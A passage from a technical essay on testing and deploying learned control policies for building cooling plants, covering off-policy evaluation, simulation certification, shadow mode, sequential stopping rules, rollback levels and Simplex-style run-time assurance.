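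Adding a little randomness to the incumbent helps more directly. Jiang and Xie note that companies often do this where each decision stands alone, as in news recommendation. The invented operator could have its rules keep their usual setpoint 90% of the time, raise it half a degree 5% of the time, and lower it half a degree the other 5%. But a new policy that always chose the warmer setting would have a ratio of 20 at every step, and a weight of 8,000 after three steps. The operator could learn from the logs the effect of one five-minute change, but not of an afternoon of such changes. The random changes are also a small live experiment, so they need the same limits as the learned policy.

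Better estimators make use of the fact that many different histories lead to the same state. Fitted-Q evaluation, which Jiang and Xie describe, learns a function *f*(*s*, *a*) for the total reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s*. It starts with a guess and repeatedly fits *f* to

*r* + γ *f*(*s*′, π(*s*′))

the reward in the logs plus the discounted value, according to the previous fit, of continuing with the new policy from the next state *s*′. It needs no product of ratios and can escape the exponential growth in error. However, the logs must cover the states and actions the new policy would reach, and the fitted model must be flexible enough. Deterministic rules usually fail the first condition.

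Even good coverage is sometimes not enough to evaluate a new policy from logged data. In *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, Jajoo (2026) constructed two possible worlds, each with two identical-looking lanes. The traveller's first step forward leads into a different lane in each world. Gates along the way can reset the lane, and only a noisy reward at the end depends on it. The new policy never uses a gate. The old policy chooses every action at least a sixth of the time, but it usually passes through a gate at some point, which erases the evidence of which world it is in. With 24 steps, only about one logged episode in 22,000 contains anything useful.

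The best possible estimator, with full knowledge of both candidate worlds, needs 43 logged episodes to be right nine times in ten when episodes last 4 steps, and 143,982 when they last 24. Seven fresh episodes under the new policy are enough at any length. This is a deliberately bad case, and most plants should be easier. But real plants also have states that no sensor measures, such as the heat stored in their walls, and controllers that depend on what they did earlier, because a chiller must not restart too soon. When the logs are this uninformative, a short, well-guarded live trial is a better use of time than a larger study of the logs.

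### Testing how a model responds to its actions

Luo and colleagues wrote what they called unit tests to catch prediction models that ignored the actions. Each test changed only one action in a single data point and compared the resulting change in the model's prediction with the change the engineers expected.

The expected changes came from specialists in building cooling and from careful comparisons within the historical data. For example, the team looked only at hours with similar outdoor conditions. At a load of about 200 tons, running two chillers used more power than running one, but at 800 tons it used less. A model that predicted the same power for one chiller and two at 200 tons had therefore failed, however accurately it predicted the power that the plant had actually used. The engineers eventually had a few dozen such relationships and many automatically generated tests. They combined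 the results into one score,

score = average over relationships *r* of [ average over data points *d* of |predicted<sub>*d,r*</sub> − expected<sub>*d,r*</sub>| / norm<sub>*r*</sub> ]

where both values are changes in the prediction and norm<sub>*r*</sub> puts the relationships on a common scale. A lower score is better. It became the main deciding factor in whether to deploy a new model.

To improve the score, the team gave each group of predictions its own small set of inputs, so that the model had fewer ways to predict energy use from the weather alone. The engineers accepted that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The model still had not learned how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although those pumps use a lot of power. One remedy was to use only BCOOLER's own data and discard roughly ten times as much data collected under the old rules. This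 was possible only because BCOOLER had already been running the plant.

An average score can hide a serious error on one relationship. Suppose the invented operator scores two models on 30 relationships. The first has an error of 0.15 on all of them. The second has an error of 0.10 on 29 and 1.0 on the last, because its predictions don't respond to the pumps at all. The second model has the better average, 0.13, but it would choose pump settings with almost no information about their effects. The operator therefore also sets a maximum error for each relationship. The tests still check only relationships that someone thought of, one action at a time. A model could pass them all and be wrong about the combined effect of warmer water and a slower pump.

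### Simulation

Unlike logs, a simulator can show the states that the new policy's actions lead to. It can also simulate a heatwave, a stuck valve and a failed sensor on the same afternoon. The invented operator could simulate the 6,300 site-days for each controller in its planned comparison without waiting ten months. The confidence interval would be narrow, but it would reflect only chance variation within the simulator. Running the simulator for longer does not reduce its errors, and a policy trained there may have learned to exploit them. An advantage in simulation can therefore disappear on the real system, as in the industrial energy trial described earlier.

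One way to check the simulator is to run the incumbent policy in it and compare the results with the incumbent's logs. A match is necessary, but it tests the simulator only under the conditions the incumbent creates. If the simulator models a chiller incorrectly at 10°C and the incumbent never went above 8°C, the comparison will not reveal the error.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a way of turning simulated tests into a launch decision. The user first writes a "deployment contract", which states the mix of operating conditions the policy must handle, the highest acceptable probability of failure (5% by default), an error rate for the certification (10%) and a fallback controller. In the experiments, 70% of the mix was normal operation and 30% was stress, such as sensor noise or delays. A policy failed in a given condition if its score fell below 0.8, where

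score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run)

In a single score, quick recovery can offset extra violations, so an operator with separate guardrails would need a separate test for each one.

The method has three stages. It begins by searching the simulated conditions for the boundary between passing and failing, concentrating on places where the outcome is uncertain and the conditions are likely under the contract. A neural network then turns the results into *p̂*, a predicted risk. Finally, the method adds a safety margin *q*, based on how badly the network underestimated the risk of other policies whose safety was already known. The decision is:

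- Deploy if *p̂* + *q* ≤ 0.05.
- Do not deploy if *p̂* > 0.05.
- Otherwise abstain, and leave the fallback controller in charge.

With *q* = 0.02, a policy with a predicted risk of 0.02 passes, one with 0.04 leads to an abstention and one with 0.07 fails. To set *q*, Jang and colleagues give each of about 500 calibration policies a score of zero if it is safe and 1 − *p̂* if it is unsafe, and take roughly the 90th percentile. The rule can approve a policy only if *q* is small enough, which requires that no more than about a tenth of the calibration policies are both unsafe and given a predicted risk below 0.95. If the network predicts risk poorly, or too many of the policies are unsafe, the rule approves nothing.

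The tests used two simulated plants. One was a private simulator of a paper machine with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, which had to keep the paper's weight within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. The other was the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant with 52 measured variables, 12 controls and 21 kinds of disturbance. On average, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe (3.7% on the paper machine and 5.1% on the chemical plant), which Jang and colleagues call the false-go rate. The method gave a definite answer for 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. Without the option to abstain, the false-go rate was 16.4%.

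In the paper's headline comparison, DEPLOY-RL appears to halve the false-go rate of a method that scored 8.6%. A stronger competitor appears only in a second table, which compares the methods at the same share of definite answers. There, DEPLOY-RL's rate was 4.8%, a third lower than the competitor's 7.2%. That is still a useful improvement, but all of these figures come from the developers' own simulations.

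The formal guarantee is also weaker than one might infer from the 4.4% figure. It limits the probability that a policy is both approved and unsafe to 10%, measured over all the policies considered, not just those approved. If the method considers 100 policies and approves 20, the guarantee still holds when 10 of those 20 are unsafe. A policy also counts as safe if it fails in no more than 5% of the simulated conditions, a limit that an operator might find far too lenient for serious overheating.

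Even this guarantee depends on the new policy coming from the same process as the calibration policies, which Jang and colleagues produced by training 18 configurations from 28 random starting points. An operator who trains many policies and submits the best one breaks this assumption, as does one who keeps retraining while the plant changes. The calibration data must also be separate from the data used in the search and to train the network, and the network must stay fixed. I expect the first condition to cause the most trouble, because developers normally pick the best policy.

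The contract also has to match real operation. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the false-go rate rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration lowered the rate at 30% to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues say their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator, and they recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode before it takes control.

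### Shadow mode

Shadow mode tests the software under real conditions. BCOOLER had to choose an action within a minute of receiving fresh readings, and some readings were missing, frozen or physically impossible. A few weeks of shadow mode show whether the policy handles such data, whether it responds in time and how often its limits rule out every action. Engineers can also compare its choices with the existing controller's. Luo and colleagues did this regularly to check that BCOOLER was working and to learn how it saved energy.

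But the policy's outputs never affect the readings it receives later. Suppose that at two o'clock it outputs 7.5°C while the incumbent sets 6.5°C. At five past two, the policy receives readings from a building that the incumbent has just cooled with 6.5°C water. None of the 288 decisions it makes in a day therefore tests how it would handle the effects of its own earlier decisions.

A high rate of agreement is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If the two controllers agree on 95% of decisions and disagreements fall at random, the first disagreement comes after 20 decisions on average, or an hour and forty minutes. From then on, the building under live control would be in a state that the policy had helped to cause, whereas shadow mode keeps it on the path set by the incumbent. A disagreement also does not show which controller was right, because only the incumbent's choice is carried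 out and has an outcome.

The hypothetical operator runs the policy in shadow mode in all 40 buildings for two weeks, which gives 161,280 decisions. At the incumbent's usual rate, five or six serious excursions should occur in that time. For each one, the chief engineer checks what the policy chose in the hour before. If it chose warmer water as the building was already heating up, the launch stops. If it chose colder water, that is encouraging, though nobody can tell whether the colder water would have prevented the excursion.

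The operator's rules are deterministic, so it does not use off-policy evaluation to pass or fail a policy. An operator whose incumbent makes varied choices could use all four gates:

| Gate | Evidence needed | Typical failure | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy evaluation | Logs with known probabilities for every action the policy might take, and a lower bound above the incumbent's value on data kept back for one test | A few unusual days determine the estimate, or harm from untried actions counts as zero | Further offline tests |
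| Model unit tests | Predictions that change in the right direction and by about the right amount, with a maximum error for each relationship | The model ignores one action, or is wrong about a combination that nobody tested | Use of the model to choose actions in simulation or shadow mode |
| Simulation | A simulator that reproduces plant data kept back from its development, and a pass under an agreed mix of normal and stress conditions | The policy exploits an error in the simulator, or real conditions differ from the mix | Shadow mode |
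| Shadow mode | Several weeks of permitted actions, delivered on time, with an explanation for each large disagreement | The policy never meets the states its own actions would cause | Live control of one building, within a narrow operating range and with the fallback controller ready |

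## Setting the conditions that stop a live trial

Once a learned policy is running real plants, the operator can't spend two weeks studying each bad result, so it needs to set conditions before the trial for ending or pausing live control. Some harms are so severe that a single event should trigger a stop. Others, such as serious temperature excursions, also happen under the incumbent, so only an unusual number of them counts against the policy. Measures such as room comfort produce thousands of readings a day, and the operator needs a statistical test to tell whether they have got worse. The trial also has to stop when a sensor or the monitoring software fails and nobody can tell what is happening.

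A trial that ends without a stop does not show that the policy is safe, because stop conditions are triggered by evidence of harm. The launch gate at the end requires evidence that any harm is within the margin.

### Single events that always stop the trial

The invented operator stops the trial after any one of these events:

- A chiller's freeze protection shuts it down.
- The software sends a plant an action outside the operating range.
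- Three or more buildings have a serious excursion within the same hour.
- Heat forces a tenant to close part of a building.

The first two conditions stop the trial before any damage occurs. Freeze protection trips before the water freezes, and an action outside the range means the software meant to block it has failed, even if the action was harmless. The third condition catches a fault in the shared software, which could affect every building at once.

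The stop conditions do not include a brief breach of a limit, because a rule that reacted to a single reading of 9.1°C would soon stop any controller. Luo and colleagues tolerated small violations in their cooling trials, and the invented operator's incumbent controller also sometimes goes above 9°C.

A monitor can ignore brief problems by requiring several bad readings in a row before it stops a test. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitors at Meta. Meta tests new recommendation software on recorded user requests before releasing it, but the software can still call live services and crash them. Each monitor waits through a warm-up period, then checks at fixed intervals and cancels the test after a set number of consecutive violations. A single reading without a violation resets the count.

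Over three months, the monitors cancelled about 5% of one ranking service's experiments. In a separate 16-day period, the median time from the first observed violation to cancellation was 62 seconds for monitors of the live service's health and 121 seconds for monitors that traced errors to a particular experiment. Neither figure includes the time before the fault was first detected. Nadgowda and colleagues point out that monitoring limits how long a fault lasts but cannot prevent instant damage, such as a single malformed request that disables a server. A chiller plant likewise needs action limits and cut-out switches for any harm that can occur before the monitor responds.

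### Missing data and failed monitoring

A policy can appear safe because its sensors have stopped working. The operator allows one or two missing readings, and the plant keeps its last settings in the meantime. After three missing readings in a row, or 15 minutes, the incumbent takes over, because the policy predicts only that far ahead from the last good reading.

Implausible readings also stop the policy in the affected building. The operator's software checks for supply water that appears warmer than the water returning from the rooms, and for a temperature that stays the same to the last decimal for an hour while the cooling load changes. Bad data can cause false alarms and hide real ones, as Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) note in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, which describes Uber's system for releasing app features. In that system, the platform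 team and the feature's developers both investigate data-quality warnings.

The monitoring software can fail too, and a crashed monitor raises no alarms, so the operator's monitor sends each plant a signal every minute. If ten minutes pass without one, the plant's own control system returns to the incumbent's rules. The ten-minute timer has to run inside the building, because otherwise a broken network connection could cut off the monitor and also prevent the return to those rules.

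### Counting rarer events

Suppose the policy controls ten of the 40 buildings for 30 days, or 300 site-days. At the incumbent's rate of one serious excursion per 100 site-days, those buildings would have three. The operator decides to stop the trial if there are eight.

If excursions happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. When *m* events are expected, the chance of *k* or more is

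P(*N* ≥ *k*) = 1 − Σ<sub>i=0…k−1</sub> e<sup>−m</sup> *m*<sup>i</sup> / *i*!

This gives the following chances of stopping within the 30 days:

| Stop at | Incumbent's rate (3 expected) | Doubled rate (6 expected) | Tripled rate (9 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th excursion | 8.4% | 55% | 88% |
| 7th | 3.4% | 39% | 79% |
| 8th | 1.2% | 26% | 68% |
| 10th | 0.1% | 8% | 41% |

Stopping the trial at the eighth excursion therefore halts an equally safe policy about 1.2% of the time and stops one with triple the excursion rate about 68% of the time. It would fail to stop a policy with double the rate in three trials out of four.

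The operator can update the count every five minutes without raising the 1.2% chance of a false stop, because the count never falls. If it reaches eight at any point in the month, it is still at least eight at the end. But this holds only for a fixed period. If the operator extended the trial to 60 days and kept the same threshold, an equally safe policy would have six expected excursions and a 26% chance of a false stop. With a rolling rule, such as "three excursions in any three days", the count can fall and rise many times, and each rise is another chance of a false stop.

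The rule is also slow, because even if the new policy triples the incumbent's excursion rate, the eighth excursion comes after about 27 days on average. To catch a very bad policy sooner, the operator also stops the trial if three excursions happen in the first three days. A policy as safe as the incumbent would trigger this condition about 0.4% of the time, and one with ten times the incumbent's rate would trigger it about 58% of the time.

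The count has to include every version of the policy that runs during the month. With daily retraining, a count that restarted for each version would cover only ten site-days. The expected number of excursions in that time is 0.1, so the count would almost never reach eight.

These figures change if excursions cluster. Suppose each hot afternoon that causes trouble produces four excursions. Three expected excursions then amount to 0.75 expected clusters, and two clusters are enough to stop the trial. An equally safe policy would be stopped about 17% of the time, compared with 1.2% if excursions were independent. The chance of catching a tripled rate hardly changes, at 66%.

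The remedy is to count related events as one episode. Nadgowda and colleagues did this in their study of crashes on Meta's prediction servers, treating crashes of the same task no more than ten minutes apart as one episode. Repeated bursts accounted for 39% of the crashes but only 11% of the episodes. The hypothetical operator could likewise count all excursions on the same afternoon as one episode. It would then have to recount the incumbent's records in the same way and choose a new threshold. A bad retraining run that overheated ten buildings would also count as one episode, but the separate stop for three buildings in the same hour covers that case.

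### Why hourly checks inflate false alarms

A frequent measure, unlike a running count, can get worse and then recover. The operator measures comfort as the share of room-temperature readings within 1°C of the setpoint. Even if both controllers are equally good, the difference between their shares drifts up and down as data arrive.

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator looks once, at a time chosen in advance. Each extra look raises that chance. With two looks it is about 8%, because the second look includes the data from the first. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* puts it close to 10% in a two-look example. If hourly data vary independently, looking every hour for 30 days, or 720 times, would produce at least one false alarm about half the time.

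With a sequential test, experimenters can check the data repeatedly without exceeding the test's stated error rate. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, define an "always valid" p-value as one that keeps this guarantee even if users choose when to stop based on the data.

### How a sequential test keeps its error rate

In a simple example using excursion counts, ten buildings run the learned policy and 30 run the incumbent. If the two policies are equally safe, the next excursion has a 1/4 chance of happening in a learned-policy building. If the learned policy triples the excursion rate, the chance is 1/2, because ten buildings at three times the rate have as many excursions as the other 30.

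The operator keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each excursion in a building running the learned policy multiplies the score by 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 2, and each excursion in a building running the incumbent policy multiplies it by 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. The score is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a tripled rate explains the data than an equal rate does. This procedure is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), one of the earliest sequential tests according to *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024).

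If the controllers are equally safe, the average multiplier is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. His chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, because otherwise he could plan to quit at £20 and make a profit on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is likewise at most α, however often anyone checks it. For α = 0.05, the operator stops the trial when the score reaches 20.

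If the learned-policy buildings have five excursions before the other buildings have any, the score reaches 32 and the trial stops. The eighth excursion in the learned-policy buildings also stops it if the others have had no more than six. A hot month that raises both groups' rates equally does not cause extra false alarms, whereas it would under the fixed threshold of eight. But the test is less sensitive. If the rate in the learned-policy buildings triples in an ordinary month, the expected count is nine excursions in each group, which would give a score of only about 13.

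Software companies face a similar problem when error rates change over the day. In *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, Lindon and Malek describe sequential tests they developed at Netflix for counts such as the errors produced by competing versions of a program. The tests also cover counts whose rates vary over time.

### The mixture test and its interval

For comfort, the operator doesn't know in advance how large a decline to look for. The mixture sequential probability ratio test (mSPRT) averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible effects. Let *d* be the observed difference in the comfort share, learned policy minus incumbent, and let *V* be the variance of that difference, which is its standard error squared. For one possible true effect δ, the likelihood ratio against no effect is

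exp( *d*δ/*V* − δ²/(2*V*) )

The test assumes that possible effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance τ. Averaging the ratio over that curve gives

Λ = √( *V*/(*V*+τ) ) × exp( *d*²τ / (2*V*(*V*+τ)) )

If the policy has no effect, each of the averaged ratios is a fair bet, so their average is one too. The operator can therefore stop when Λ reaches 1/α. Taking logarithms and solving for *d* gives an interval that the operator can check at any time:

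difference ± √[ *V*(*V*+τ)/τ × (−2 log α − log(*V*/(*V*+τ))) ]

The logarithms are natural. Zhao and colleagues gave this formula for monitoring Uber's releases and tested it on hourly data. The hypothetical operator stops the trial if the whole interval is below zero, which means comfort has declined.

Suppose *V* = 0.0001, so the standard error is one percentage point. The operator sets τ = 0.0004, for typical effects of about two points, and α = 0.05. Then

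- *V*(*V*+τ)/τ = 0.000125
- −2 log 0.05 = 5.99 and −log 0.2 = 1.61, which add up to 7.60
- √(0.000125 × 7.60) = 0.031

The interval is the observed difference plus or minus about 3.1 percentage points. It would be ±2.0 points if the data were analyzed only once, at a planned time. If comfort were 2.5 points lower under the learned policy, an ordinary test would trigger an alarm but the mSPRT would not. With twice as much data, *V* would halve and the interval would narrow to ±2.1 points, so the same difference would stop the trial.

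The choice of τ affects the speed of the test but not its false-alarm rate. Zhao and colleagues found that the test detects an effect soonest when τ is the square of the true effect, but nobody knows the true effect beforehand. It is safer to guess high. If the operator assumed typical effects of 20 points instead of two, the interval in the example would widen only from ±3.1 to ±3.5. If the operator assumed 0.2 points, it would widen to ±12.5.

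The formula assumes the difference follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for thousands of comfort readings but not for three excursions. It also needs an accurate *V*. Readings from the same room tend to rise and fall together, so treating them as independent makes *V* too small.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. Netflix monitors how long a title takes to start after someone presses play, and two versions can have the same average delay even if one makes some viewers wait much longer. The comfort share is safer than the average room temperature in this respect, because a warm room cannot cancel out a cold one.

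### How Spotify chooses its tests

Spotify uses group sequential tests, which divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the checks. An operator who skips a check can save its share for later. These tests need a planned sample size and become impractical beyond a few hundred checks.

Spotify compared several methods in a simulation with 500 observations in each group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The percentages show how often each method detected the effect, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%:

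| Method | 14 checks | 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Group sequential test with the correct planned size | 90% | Not practical |
| mSPRT tuned to the true effect | 72% | 77% |
| Ordinary test with 5% divided by the number of checks | 75% | 40% |

The group sequential test did best, but its false-alarm rate rose to about 7% or 8% when the trial ran well past its planned size. For the invented operator, this test would suit a 30-day trial with one check a day, while the mSPRT would be a better choice for hourly checks.

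Spotify's *Lesson 2*, part of a course for people running experiments, says teams should normally judge success at the end rather than stop early for good results, but test for deterioration and data quality throughout. The operator can do the same by checking for harm every hour and calculating the energy savings once, at the end.

Some A/B testing products offer Bayesian methods, which start from an assumed range of effects and update it as data arrive. Spotify disputes the common claim that these methods need no correction for repeated looks. Most products assume that every effect is equally likely and stop when the probability of an improvement passes a threshold, which gives the same false-alarm rate as repeatedly checking an ordinary test. Stopping on a likelihood ratio averaged over plausible effects does control the rate, but this is the same method as the mSPRT.

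### Stopping rules for comparing robot policies

Robotics researchers also have to judge learned policies from a few expensive trials. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed STEP, a test for comparing two policies when each trial ends in success or failure. The researcher sets limits on the number of trials and the error rate, then uses the test after each pair of trials to decide whether to conclude that one policy is better or run another pair. When the team instead repeated a standard test after every pair, the error rate exceeded the 5% limit.

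In one experiment, a robot folded a towel successfully in 56% of 50 trials with one policy and 92% with another. The sequential test STEP would have needed only 19 trials of each policy to detect the difference. In a second experiment, two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and neither STEP nor the other sequential tests reached a decision. The policy with the higher success rate may well have been better, but 100 trials were not enough to tell. A building trial that ends without a stop can be just as inconclusive.

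More detailed measurements can lead to earlier decisions. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1. Its evidence starts at 1, and each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>)

where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>0</sub> are the new and old policies' scores and ξ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The method chooses ξ before seeing each pair and stops at 1/α. On five tasks with real robots, a fixed design used 500 trials. STEP, which recorded only success or failure, would have used 376, and N-SCORE with partial credit for unfinished tasks would have used 286.

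These methods need independent trials. A researcher can put the towel back and start again, but a building keeps heat from the previous hour. The operator could treat a whole day as one trial, although even days are not independent during a week-long heatwave.

### False stops and late stops

A lower threshold catches harm sooner but stops more safe policies. The best choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and how likely the policy is to be harmful. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the policy triples the excursion rate and a 90% chance that it is as safe as the incumbent. Stopping at the sixth excursion instead of the eighth raises the overall chance of a false stop by 6.5 percentage points and lowers the overall chance of missing a tripled rate by 2.1 points. Stopping at the sixth is therefore better if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false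 stop.

The operator needs two weeks to restart a trial, and a harmful policy that the count misses must still pass the ten-month comparison. The operator estimates that a miss is about twice as bad as a false stop and keeps the threshold at eight. If the incumbent could take over for a day and hand back control easily, the operator should choose a lower threshold.

False stops do even less harm in Meta's tests. About 81% of the monitors' cancellations came from a detector that checked for crashes in the live service but could not identify which experiment, if any, had caused them, so one disturbance could cancel several experiments. Accepting such false stops is reasonable when developers can simply rerun a test.

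More than half of a rule's stops can be false even when its false-alarm rate is only 5%. Suppose an operator tests 100 versions, of which 95 are safe and five are harmful. A rule with that false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting harm would stop about five safe versions and four harmful ones. *Beyond Binary Success* confuses the chance of a false alarm with the chance that an alarm is false. Its main theorem is stated as a limit on the chance that the new policy is no better once the test has declared it better, but the proof limits only the chance of declaring it better when it is not.

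### Many metrics and delayed harm

If any one of several metrics can stop the trial, each adds to the risk of a false stop. Four independent tests, each run at the 5% significance level, would stop a harmless policy up to 19% of the time, and testing each metric separately in ten buildings could raise this to 87%. The risk does not accumulate this way for a launch gate that requires every guardrail to pass.

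The simplest remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of tests. In the comfort example, this would widen the interval from ±3.1 points to ±3.6 for four tests and ±4.3 for 40. The operator can also give the more serious metrics a larger share of the error rate, so that those metrics trigger an alarm sooner.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) compares several policies by dividing the allowed error rate among all the pairs to be ranked. Once the test settles one pair, that pair's share passes to the others, which then need less evidence. The method needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than existing methods with comparable guarantees. It would help an operator choose among candidate policies but not monitor one for harm, because the first alarm ends the trial and leaves no later test to use the saved share.

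Some harms appear too late for any of these tests. A policy that starts the chillers too often may wear them out over five years, so a 30-day trial has to count starts as a substitute for wear and assume that more starts mean more wear. *PROXIMA* (2026) notes that sequential tests assume the monitored metric is the true outcome. Here, the tests guarantee an error rate for the number of starts, but not for wear. A substitute that is accurate on average can also be misleading for some groups. Starts might predict wear well in new chillers and badly in old ones, so the maintenance manager should check the substitute separately for each group.

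Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* reports that open-ended metrics, whose totals keep growing during the trial, can raise the false-alarm rate of standard sequential tests. Measuring every building over a fixed period is safer, for example by counting chiller starts in its first seven days under each controller.

### Who may override a stop

*AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which software agents propose and test changes to a recommendation service. A severe decline blocks a change automatically, while a moderate one sends it to a person for review so that the system does not discard useful changes over a borderline result. Some measures are only for information.

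Reviewing before stopping is risky for a cooling plant because the building may keep getting hotter while someone reads the report, so the invented operator stops the policy first and reviews afterwards. Anyone on site may stop the policy without giving a reason, but only the operations manager may restart it, and she must record why. If the cause was a single event on the list, the chief engineer must also agree that the event cannot happen again.

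Overrides weaken the stopping rule. If managers override half of all stops, whatever their cause, a rule that would catch a tripled excursion rate 68% of the time would catch it only 34% of the time. The operations manager may therefore remove an excursion from the count only with evidence that it did not happen, such as a faulty sensor. The count then returns to seven and the trial resumes. If the excursions were real and engineers change the policy to prevent them, they test the changed policy in a new trial, and the old trial stays on record as stopped.

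## Returning control to the old system

When the operator stops a learned policy, another controller has to take over a plant that is running and may already be too warm. The rollback can range from blocking one setpoint to removing the policy from every building. A smaller rollback keeps more of the energy savings but is more likely to leave the fault in place.

### Five levels of rollback

The invented operator prepares five responses, from smallest to largest:

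| Level | What triggers it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Veto one action | The policy proposes something outside its operating range | The policy may propose the same action five minutes later |
| Hand one building to the fallback controller | The water gets too warm, readings go missing, or someone on site asks for it | The same software still runs the other buildings |
| Restore the previous model | Trouble starts in several buildings soon after retraining | Bad data may still be in the training set, so the next retraining repeats the mistake |
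| Withdraw part of the operating range | Harm occurs mainly in some conditions, such as hot afternoons | The policy may also do badly just inside the new boundary |
| Stop the whole fleet | A fault in the shared software, or any event that stops the trial | Every building depends on the fallback at the same moment |

A veto can also corrupt the training data. Suppose the policy proposes a water temperature of 8°C and the plant's own safety check changes this to 7°C. If the log records only the proposed temperature, the model will learn that water at 8°C takes as much energy as water at 7°C. The log therefore has to record both the action the policy proposed and the one the plant carried out.

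Rolling back is harder when the policy retrains every day. If a sensor went wrong ten days ago, the nine previous versions were also trained on its bad readings. The operator therefore keeps one older version that passed all the tests before launch, and restores that one.

Tesla has used a software update to withdraw part of a system's operating range. Its Full Self-Driving Beta was a driver-assistance system that selected owners tested on public roads. From October 2020, it included a "rolling stop" function that let the car pass some stop signs without stopping completely. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the company met the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, twice in January 2022 to discuss the function, and decided to disable it the day after the second meeting. The function had been in use for 15 months, so the regulator's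 questions seem to have prompted the withdrawal, rather than any threshold set in advance.

If the operator can't explain a problem, it rolls back the whole fleet rather than only the affected buildings. If that turns out to be needless, the operator loses about two weeks of energy savings, because restarting takes that long. Leaving an unexplained fault in the other buildings could do far more harm.

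### How run-time assurance works

The Simplex architecture is the standard design for handing over control in time. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way to upgrade factory software without halting production. Many plants kept outdated controllers because a faulty upgrade could stop the whole process. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and added any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

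Engineers now use the broader term *run-time assurance* for designs of this kind. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the basic procedure, which the software repeats at every decision:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state the system would be in after that action.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller, starting from that state, could still keep the system within its limits.
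4. If so, the software carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback's action.

The software therefore switches before the system breaks a limit. A car driving towards a wall shows why it has to. At speed *v*, with maximum braking *a*, the car can stop within a distance *d* only if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is only 20 metres from a wall, no controller can stop it in time, so the monitor has to apply the brakes while the car is still at least 25 metres away.

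Fighter jets use the same method with a human in place of the learned policy. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that it was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

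Engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance, as in the car example. This may be impossible for a complicated system, so the monitor can instead simulate the fallback's response from each new state. The simulation adapts more easily to changing conditions, but it needs a good model of the system, and its errors tend to grow the further ahead it runs.

The original design also required engineers to prove beforehand that the fallback was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaced that proof with checks during operation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the fallback keeps generating plans for reaching safety, and the monitor stores the latest one that passes its checks. If the next plan fails, the system follows the stored one. Mehmood and colleagues used this approach to prevent collisions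 in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The invented operator gets a weaker guarantee. Its fallback is the incumbent, which has one serious excursion per 100 site-days, so there is no state from which the fallback is certain to keep the water below 9°C. Switching in time can prevent excursions that the learned policy would have caused, but not those that the incumbent would also have had. If a chiller breaks down, for example, the water may keep warming under either controller.

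The monitor must also keep working when the learned policy's software crashes. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran a neural network and a simpler controller on one chip, but in two isolated software environments. They put the monitor, the simpler controller, and the connections to sensors and motors in the protected environment, so the monitor could take over if the network's output was bad or arrived too late. In tests on a pendulum and a small wheeled robot, the design prevented faults caused by the network.

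### Working out when to switch

At full load, water in the operator's plants can warm by 0.2°C a minute. The operator takes a reading every five minutes, and the fallback needs another three minutes to take effect. The water can therefore warm for eight minutes after the last acceptable reading, so the trigger has to be

9.0 − 0.2 × (5 + 3) = 7.4°C

Suppose the reading at noon is 7.39°C, just below the trigger. At 12:05, the water is at 8.39°C and the plant switches to the fallback. At 12:08, the water reaches 8.99°C and the fallback begins to cool it. With a trigger of 8°C, the water could have reached almost 9.6°C.

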